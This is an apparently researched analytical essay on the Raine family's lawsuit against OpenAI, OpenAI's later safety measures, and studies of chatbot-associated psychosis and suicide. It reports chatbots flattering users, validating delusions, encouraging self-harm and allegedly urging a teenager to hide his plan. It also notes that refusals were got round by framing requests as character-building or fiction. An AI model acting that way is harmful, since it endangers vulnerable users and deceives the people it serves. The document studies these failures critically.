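Memory and constant availability also make a chatbot useful, so a jury may be reluctant to call either a defect. The family has a stronger claim that OpenAI left out a safeguard. In their *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), filed that October, the parents point out that ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, and argue that OpenAI could have made it end conversations about suicide just as firmly. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence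 and 23 with more than 90%. If OpenAI had set ChatGPT to stop and refer him to human help at the 90% level, it could have done so 23 times.

Those figures need checking against OpenAI's own records. The software was also unreliable, since the parents say it gave a risk score of zero to an image he uploaded on his last night. An automatic stop would have failed at that moment, although it could have worked at many earlier points.

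### From carelessness towards intent

The amended complaint contains the same seven legal claims as the original but describes OpenAI's conduct differently. In August the Raines had written that OpenAI's Model Spec was "designed to prevent the very harm" that killed Adam. They dropped those words in October and alleged that the company had deliberately rewritten its rules to keep suicidal users talking. They cite three versions:

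- **July 2022:** Guidelines told the model to refuse inappropriate requests with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The list of inappropriate content included material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
- **8 May 2024:** Five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the first Model Spec said the model should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It should not "change or quit the conversation".
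- **12 February 2025:** A revision left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it in a section about taking extra care. The model still had to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm, and still had to stay in the conversation.

This history helps the family because a rule that OpenAI had already used would be good evidence that a safer design was feasible. It also lets them accuse OpenAI of making a choice, rather than of rushing a launch and writing muddled instructions. In Deborah Stone's terms, this moves the accusation from an inadvertent cause towards an intentional one. The Raines accuse OpenAI of "oppression and malice", which can bring punitive damages in California if proved by clear and convincing evidence. They don't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die, because conscious disregard for safety can be enough.

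OpenAI's motive is harder to establish than the changes in wording. The Raines read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote is about content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and doesn't clearly apply to a teenager who says he is in despair. They also write elsewhere in the *First Amended Complaint* that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", which seems to conflict with their claim that OpenAI had abolished refusals. Both statements could be true if OpenAI distinguished requests for instructions from conversations about feelings, but that distinction is reasonable and would help the company.

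OpenAI may also have had a safety reason to keep ChatGPT talking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off these conversations because users found it jarring. The chatbot was supposed to continue while directing people to helplines. A person in crisis might well experience a flat refusal as another rejection. In September 2025 a group of clinicians proposed a middle course, in which ChatGPT would immediately say that it was not human and could not provide the support the person needed, and would advise them to contact someone they trusted or a crisis line. The Raines cite this proposal against OpenAI, although it differs somewhat from the rule they want restored.

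The Raines also rely on timing, alleging that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold after the February revision. But a new rule affects ChatGPT only once engineers have trained or instructed a model to follow it, and a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used the chatbot more under any rules.

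The new emphasis on intent made one of OpenAI's admissions awkward for the family. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. The Raines quote this as proof that the company knew about a defect, but they also call it a "distraction" because it makes the failure sound accidental, and they now allege a deliberate decision. A jury could accept both explanations, since a company can choose to keep a conversation going and also fail to keep it safe.

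### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's answer of 25 November is strongest on causation. According to Insurance Journal, the company's lawyers cited Adam's statements that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and more than 100 occasions on which the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people. He also told the chatbot that he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored. His parents' own pleading supports the claim about when his suicidal thoughts began, because it quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

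Besides disputing causation, OpenAI's lawyers blamed any harm at least partly on the teenager's misuse of the product, his "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to "obvious signs of distress", according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. They said he had tried to get around the safeguards. His parents accept that he did, for example by claiming to be "building a character", but say it was easy. OpenAI also maintained that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing, and it invoked Section 230, which Character.AI had not done.

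OpenAI's terms of use provided another defence. Gizmodo noted that they required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to bypass its protections. Under the terms, people also used the chatbot at their "sole risk" and were not to rely on its output as their only source of truth.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". He said the company had ignored the rushed testing, the changes to the Model Spec and the last hours of Adam's life. He also objected to OpenAI faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

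ChatGPT was not a but-for cause of Adam's death if he would have died at about the same time without it. His history of suicidal thoughts makes that possible but doesn't show that it is likely, because most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, and he had lived with them for about five years. To decide what would have happened without ChatGPT, a jury would need to know what changed in his final months, and ChatGPT was one of the things that changed.

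The 100 referrals help OpenAI less than they first appear to. The Raines count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made. The counts of referrals and mentions can both be correct, though they don't give a referral rate because one message can contain several mentions. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue a harmful conversation, which is roughly the failure OpenAI had described in August. Each referral is also a sign that ChatGPT had responded to a possible danger.

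The argument that other people failed to respond to Adam's distress has a similar weakness. If the signs were obvious to those around him, they should have been at least as obvious to a company whose software processed every message. And if ChatGPT urged him to hide his plan, as alleged, it helped keep his family from responding.

### Whether foreseeable use can be misuse

Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if the defendant proves that it was too extraordinary to foresee and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Using a screwdriver as a chisel is misuse, but it would not meet this test because toolmakers know that people do it.

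OpenAI would find that standard hard to meet. Its terms prohibited self-harm, so the company had thought of the possibility. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and the February 2025 Model Spec gave such instructions as an example of harm a model could do by simply obeying a user. OpenAI also prohibited bypassing safeguards, which shows it expected some people to try. The parental consent rule is weak evidence too if, as the Raines allege, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16 and the service kept running.

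The company could concede that it foresaw distressed teenagers but argue that it could not have foreseen one who gave false explanations for months and ignored repeated referrals. This narrower argument is more plausible, but such persistence is common in suicidal people, and pretending to write fiction was already a well-known way to get around a chatbot's refusals.

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. California juries may divide responsibility between a defective product and a careless user, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and George McGee. OpenAI allowed for such a division by pleading that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part". But a jury would have to judge Adam against a reasonably careful person of his age.

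The contract terms add little to the misuse defence, and are better evidence of what OpenAI expected than of what Adam agreed to. Minors in California can usually cancel their contracts, and a company generally can't use a disclaimer to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers.

OpenAI has a better defence in the law on suicide than in misuse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a merely negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person who died understood the act and could have resisted the impulse. The court allowed a claim more readily where the defendant had intended to cause serious distress. This gives plaintiffs a reason to allege intent, although the Raines accuse OpenAI of meaning to create dependence, not distress. It is also unclear how a court would apply this old personal injury rule to a conversation that allegedly encouraged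 the suicide directly.

### What OpenAI changed

While its lawyers prepared this defence, OpenAI announced a series of safety measures.

| Date | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Post acknowledging weaker safeguards in long conversations and gaps in blocking; plans for parental controls and easier access to emergency help | Mostly promises |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with linked accounts, age-appropriate replies and alerts about acute distress | Families have to set them up |
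| September 2025 | Routing of some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which take longer to work through a reply | Software has to recognise the distress |
| October 2025 | Update to GPT-5, with test results published on 27 October | OpenAI set and ran the tests |
| January 2026 | Age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor and applies stricter settings | Estimates can be wrong |
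| May 2026 | Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has chosen | Optional, and only for adults |

The lawsuit probably affected the timing of OpenAI's response more than its content. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it had planned to say more after its next major update but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it speak sooner. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said the company had begun building tools for families earlier that year. OpenAI met that deadline. Alerts to a trusted contact, which it had also raised as an idea on the day of the lawsuit, took more than eight months to reach users.

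The Raines called the measures "cosmetic". They complained that the controls depended on parents finding them, that GPT-4o remained available to minors, and that none of the eight members of OpenAI's new advisory council specialised in suicide prevention. They also wrote that the controls would not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. This seems to be wrong or out of date, since OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that parents receive safety notifications. But the two sides may mean different things, because an alert about acute distress does not cover every mention of suicide.

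The larger disagreement was over the remedy. The family wanted OpenAI to restore a firm refusal for everyone, while OpenAI let ChatGPT continue the conversation and tried to make it better at recognising and responding to danger. OpenAI's approach fits the amplifier frame.

On 27 October OpenAI published figures to support that approach. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version, which means undesired replies fell by about three-fifths. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

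These results suggest that the model's replies improved, but OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and used automated grading for the headline scores. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI picked cases likely to make the model fail, so the remaining 9% does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of real conversations about suicide. The tests also did not measure what happened to users afterwards.

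The Raines note that GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in tests with single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that GPT-4o had passed its tests before release, even though, as the family could point out, those tests missed the way Adam used it.

### More than a million people a week

In the same October post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

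- suicidal planning or intent: 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week
- psychosis or mania: 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once.

OpenAI warned that the estimates could change substantially, because small errors matter when a condition is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users are planning suicide, and a detector correctly flags 80 of them but also wrongly flags 70 of the other 99,900. It will flag 150 people in total, or 0.15% of users, and miss 20 who are at risk. Nearly half of its alerts will be false, even though it classifies more than 99.9% of the users who are not at risk correctly.

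All these figures are prevalences, meaning the share of users who show a sign in a given period. They don't show whether ChatGPT caused, worsened or relieved the distress, or had no effect on it. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal. To find an effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without the chatbot, or how users changed over time.

The same problem affects an estimate by Altman that the Raines quote. In a September 2025 interview, he said that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly 14,000 a week. If a tenth of them used ChatGPT, about 1,400 users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Altman's estimate therefore seems to reflect mainly how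 many people use ChatGPT, though the Raines treat it as an admission that OpenAI faces an "epidemic".

The prevalence figures make it very hard for OpenAI to argue now that suicidal users are an unforeseeable exception. But the company published them six months after Adam died, so they don't prove what it knew while he was using ChatGPT.

### Product announcements and court filings

OpenAI's public posts and its answer in court gave different impressions of ChatGPT. In October OpenAI described it as potentially "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling", but four weeks later its lawyers listed "unintended use" and "improper use" among the possible causes of Adam's death. In September OpenAI had written that it "remains accountable for the choices we make" after taking experts' advice, but in court it relied on terms that put the risk on the user. Its use of Section 230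 is also hard to reconcile with its posts, in which it explains in detail how OpenAI itself trains ChatGPT to write its replies.

Most of these statements can be true together. OpenAI said in its August post that safeguards sometimes fail in long conversations, and in its answer it denied that ChatGPT caused one particular death. But to support that denial, it would need to show what happened in that case, and its public account of long conversations closely resembles what the Raines allege.

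Legal procedure explains some of the contrast. A defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer may lose it, so lawyers tend to plead every available defence, even when some fit together poorly. OpenAI could therefore deny that ChatGPT caused the death and also say who was to blame if it did. OpenAI stressed that it was "required to respond" to the allegations, but it did not have to blame a 16-year-old for breaking its terms. Still, a company facing unlimited damages would be reluctant to give up any argument.

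The rules of evidence also influence how companies describe their improvements. California courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety change to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making repairs. But since 1974 they have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, and the Raines are suing on both grounds. So OpenAI had a reason to write about "strengthening" safeguards rather than fixing a defect. The announcements also had to reassure parents, regulators and customers, who would want to hear that the company was taking responsibility.

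OpenAI's announcements are probably the better evidence of what its engineers thought needed work, because they were voluntary and included an admission that the family's lawyers promptly used. But they were also promotional, so OpenAI had reason to present its progress favourably. Its answer to the lawsuit shows more clearly which facts it thought could defeat the claim, above all Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts.

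Outsiders could better judge the dispute over the conversations if they could read them in full. OpenAI accused the family of quoting "selective portions" and gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that the Raines wanted to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and said it would accept the court's decision about the rest. By February 2026 a California court had coordinated several similar cases against OpenAI into one proceeding.

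## What the evidence says about cause and amplification

If the Raine case goes to trial, a jury will have to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to one death. Before any family sued a chatbot company, psychiatrists were already asking more broadly whether chatbots could contribute to harm, mainly psychosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and one of its main symptoms is delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps whatever the evidence. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reports that he was concerned because the conversations seem real and because few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoid explanations.

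Østergaard's warning came from a "gut feeling" he had after trying ChatGPT. He subtitled a later editorial "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases" (Østergaard, 2025). He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until researchers had tested it.

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) distinguish three ways in which heavy chatbot use and psychosis might be connected, as one of them, Karthik Sarma, explained to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy use may be a symptom rather than a cause, like the many showers one of Sarma's patients takes when becoming manic. It may also cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it, as lack of sleep or certain drugs can. Or it may make someone already predisposed to psychosis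 become ill sooner or more severely.

Only the first possibility would mean that the chatbot did not contribute to the harm. Someone who becomes ill at 26 instead of 30 loses four healthy years, even if the illness was inevitable. The possibilities can also combine, since someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night and get worse because of it.

### A patient with several risk factors

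The UCSF group's own case shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She had experience with large language models and understood how they worked. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o. Over another sleepless night, she asked it to help her find a digital version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier.

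ChatGPT told her that it could not replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But she urged it to use "magical realism energy", and it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

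Ms. A had other risk factors, any of which might have contributed. She took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had a history of depression and anxiety, had barely slept, and described herself as prone to "magical thinking". But Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs from when the delusion was forming and concluded that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role".

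She relapsed three months later. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, and she had lost sleep because of air travel. Her ChatGPT had also switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

When a side effect disappears after a patient stops a drug and returns when the patient restarts it, doctors take this as evidence that the drug caused it. Ms. A's relapse can't isolate the chatbot's effect in the same way, because the stimulant, the lost sleep and the chatbot use all stopped and resumed together, and she started the antipsychotic when they stopped and was off it when they resumed. The relapse suggests that she could become psychotic without much validation from a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the validation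 was harmless the first time. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that a retrospective report of this kind can establish only correlation.

In other published cases, the chatbot became involved at different points. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after treatment had begun, so the chatbot may have slowed his recovery but can't have started his illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), the patient had become manic after using drugs, and the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict his doctors' advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports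 on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness as well.

### What medical records show

Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so researchers in Denmark searched for patients more systematically. They screened the electronic records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, Fortune (2026) reports. According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about chatbots, on 126 patients, and two researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of those patients. The most common was worse delusions, in 11 cases. Østergaard, who worked on the study, argued in Aarhus University's *New research* that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness.

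That is a reasonable basis for a doctor's advice, but the 38 patients don't provide a rate. A note mentions a chatbot only if the patient or doctor brought it up, so the search missed an unknown amount of both harmful and harmless use.

The largest study of this kind comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes included a relevant mention of AI. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as searching for recipes.

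The researchers then classified the chatbot's role in the first group. They judged it to be an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, and a catalyst in only three, meaning that it brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. One case fitted no category.

The apparently strong support for the amplifier frame is partly a result of the method. The researchers had already decided that chatbot use made these 28 patients worse, so the classification could not show that heavy use was only a symptom. They also relied on what clinicians happened to write down, and nobody has validated the categories clinically.

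Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in either of the other groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis are especially vulnerable to chatbots. Alternatively, people whose illness is just beginning may turn to chatbots to make sense of strange experiences, or clinicians may ask new patients more questions. A first episode also doesn't mean that someone was previously well, since 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before.

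Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied people who might never have reached a clinic. They analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected from affected people, relatives and friends. Clinicians found clear signs of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme, found in 47 reports, was that the AI was conscious.

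An earlier psychiatric diagnosis was mentioned in 32% of the reports, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about one. Among people who reported on themselves, the figure was 55%. The lower overall figure is therefore weak evidence that chatbots were making healthy people ill. The harms clustered between April and September 2025, around the time of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The update may have contributed, but the cluster could also reflect when the group collected the reports. It began in August 2025, when recent events would have been freshest in memory and press coverage was growing. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early safety signal and make no claim about cause.

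### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which a chatbot could make delusions worse, for example in a man who suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him.

1. He tells a chatbot, which treats the suspicion as reasonable because its training rewarded agreement.
2. He takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and becomes more convinced.
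3. He returns with a stronger version and new supporting details. These are now part of the conversation, and the chatbot bases its next reply on everything in the conversation so far.
4. The chatbot endorses the stronger version, and he spends less time with people who might have questioned it.

The paper's title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no human took part, so the simulation shows that this mutual reinforcement is possible, but not that it happens to people.

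*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested for a feedback loop between users and chatbots in real conversations. The study used 390,447 messages donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An AI model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot could influence each other fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot could echo the user but had no effect on what the user wrote next.

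In the model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. Users had a strong effect on chatbots, but half of it disappeared in about half a turn. Chatbots had a weaker effect on users that lasted nearly twice as long. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue, and its own earlier replies had the most persistent effect on its later ones, with a half-life of two and a half turns.

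By the model's estimates, a typical user's message had about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion when no delusional messages came before it. One unit of accumulated influence from the chatbot, on the model's logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds by 2.72 and raised the chance to about 12%. The influence was stronger than that for 14% of users' messages.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a user's next message is not the same as causing it. One difficulty is that their labels record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, not how strongly. If a chatbot responds more wildly to a user who is getting worse quickly, its reply would help predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on the user, because it would reflect something about the user's state that the labels omit.

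*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these conversations. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic.

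Much of this evidence comes from a small number of people. The two studies of chat logs use almost the same messages, and many of the participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group that attracts people who believe a chatbot harmed them. The group also supplied the 185 reports. The participants' logs can show how a conversation went wrong, but not how often similar conversations end without harm.

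### Experiments with people and with models

Randomised trials provide better evidence about cause, but researchers have used them to study milder effects than psychosis. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation for four weeks, but participants chose how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use did not come from a randomised comparison. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day.

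In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made an open model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal calculations, then randomly assigned 3,534 British adults to the different versions. Some people talked to the model every weekday for four weeks and others only once. The warmer versions, which encouraged a relationship with the user, made people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

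The trial also shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious, the subject of almost half of the delusions in the Human Line Project reports. This shows that a few weeks of ordinary conversation can influence what people believe about AI, although changing one's mind about whether AI is conscious is very different from having a delusion.

Flattery has had mixed effects in experiments. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as justified or one told to find their behaviour "morally unacceptable". People who used the flattering version were less inclined to act considerately towards others and more reliant on the AI, but some of the difference may come from the effect of criticism on the other group.

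In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found evidence against amplification. They gave 1,500 people AI advice on decisions in 30 settings. If flattery strengthened people's existing leanings, those who leaned opposite ways should have moved apart, but they moved closer together. On average, participants seemed to allow for the flattery and still learn from the advice. This is reassuring for most users, but it may not apply to people in a psychotic episode, who often lose the ability to doubt what they are told.

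Testing models with scripted users avoids exposing anyone to harm. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced 16 scripted 12-turn conversations to measure whether models confirm delusions. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models with a 30-message script in which a user gradually becomes psychotic. Because the user's messages stay the same whatever the model replies, these tests measure how a chatbot responds to delusions but not how its replies affect a person.

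*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaced the scripts with passages from the donated logs. It gave other models the conversation up to a certain point and scored the next reply. Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, rose from 32% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo to 50% from GPT-4o, then fell to 16% from GPT-5.4. Every model tested showed some of the harmful behaviours.

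The original replies in the logs scored 86%, but that figure is a misleading baseline. The researchers had chosen passages because they contained harmful behaviour, so even GPT-4o did better when it answered the same messages again. Adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points.

### What to call it

News reports usually call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. The UCSF psychiatrists say "AI-associated psychosis" because, as Sarma put it, "we don't really know what the relationship is". Moore, Anthis and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because a delusion is a symptom, while psychosis suggests a diagnosis. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses the popular term only as a descriptive label, not as a causal claim.

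Some clinicians object that the name "AI psychosis" makes an old problem look new. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed radio or television was sending them messages. Nobody concluded that radio caused schizophrenia. But the commentary accepts that a chatbot differs from a radio because it answers, and that answers that go along with a delusion are dangerous.

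A name can still be useful before anyone has settled the cause. Moore, Anthis and colleagues argue that people with words for what happened to them are more likely to come forward and get help. Researchers also need a term to search for. But a popular label can distort the evidence. Doctors who have heard of AI psychosis will ask about chatbots and write down the answers, so the number of recorded cases will rise even if the illness has not become more common.

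"Trigger" and "amplifier" both imply causation, though they sound more cautious. A trigger starts an episode and an amplifier makes it worse, but the first of Sarma's possibilities is that the chatbot did neither. Of these terms, only "AI-associated" leaves open whether the chatbot contributed.

Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, thinks chatbots generally reinforce unusual ideas rather than create them. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, he describes conviction as a scale on which only 100% counts as a delusion. A chatbot might raise someone's conviction from 20% to 30%, or from 99% to 100%. On Girgis's account, the chatbot in the second case is a but-for cause of the person's psychosis, even though it only amplified an existing idea.

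### Suicide

Girgis notes that a suicide after a chatbot reinforced suicidal thoughts is technically not AI psychosis, although he believes the same mechanism is involved. That is plausible, but the tests of the feedback loop measured delusional or paranoid statements, so they can't show that suicidal thoughts escalate in the same way.

Validation also means something different for delusions than for suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion does something clinicians avoid. But acknowledging a suicidal person's pain can help, and so can talking about their suicidal thoughts. The danger comes from endorsing death as a solution, offering practical help with suicide or discouraging the person from telling anyone. A general measure of sycophancy may miss that difference.

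Most of the evidence about suicide concerns what chatbots wrote, not its effects on users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. In *DelusionEval*, models failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, and 41% of the time when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. This supports OpenAI's statement about its safeguards weakening in long conversations, and what the Raines allege.

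Surveys suggest that harmful replies extend beyond a few famous cases. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These are the teenagers' own accounts, without the conversations, and some may have counted a clumsy reply as encouragement. But even if most of them did, many teenagers would still have received such encouragement.

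The evidence that chatbots cause deaths is much weaker. Four of the Human Line Project reports described a suicide, all secondhand. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found at least three suicides or attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. Some users say a chatbot talked them out of suicide, but the press seldom hears about such cases. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots have increased or reduced the total number of suicides.

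Current trials are too small to show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, roughly 15 in every 100,000. At that rate, researchers who followed all 3,534 people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues for four weeks would expect about 0.04 suicides. Even if chatbots doubled the risk, the trial would almost certainly record none.

### A study that could separate the explanations

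No ethics committee would let researchers give vulnerable people a chatbot designed to feed their delusions. But companies already assign different versions of a chatbot to users at random, as OpenAI did before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. With users' consent, researchers could compare the later medical records of each group in past tests like that one. This could help distinguish between Sarma's possibilities, since they predict different results.

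| Explanation | Expected result in the group with the more validating version |
|---|---|
| Heavy use is only a symptom | No more illness than in the other group |
| The chatbot causes psychosis in people who would not otherwise have had it | More people become ill, including some with no earlier signs, and the gap lasts |
| The chatbot worsens illness | Longer or more severe episodes, mainly among people with earlier signs |
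| The chatbot hastens illness | More cases at first, with the other group catching up later |

OpenAI estimates that about 7 in 10,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The study would need about 112,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in that rate. That is far more people than any university trial could enroll, but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The April test would not be ideal because the two groups had different versions only briefly.

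Medical records matter because chat logs alone could mislead. People may confide more in a warmer chatbot, so its logs could show more signs of illness even if its users were no sicker. UCSF and Stanford have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their treatment histories. It could show whether symptoms usually begin before or after heavy use, which would help test the first explanation.

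Patients can donate their own conversations, but researchers also need a comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. Companies hold those records, and they know which version each user had and when it changed. Moore, Anthis and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm.

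## Shootings and the duty to alert police, 2026

Researchers can't yet say how much chatbots add to violence or suicide, but a company may still learn that a particular user looks dangerous. Dozens of lawsuits filed in 2026 concern one such case. OpenAI banned a user's account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she attacked a school in Canada.

Most earlier chatbot suits concerned harm to the user, although the heirs of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her had blamed ChatGPT for amplifying his delusions. When the victims are other people, OpenAI can't accuse them of misusing ChatGPT, as it accused Adam Raine, or argue that they killed themselves. But the plaintiffs face a different obstacle because the attacker chose to kill, and American and Canadian courts rarely hold one party responsible for failing to prevent another's crime.

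### Tumbler Ridge

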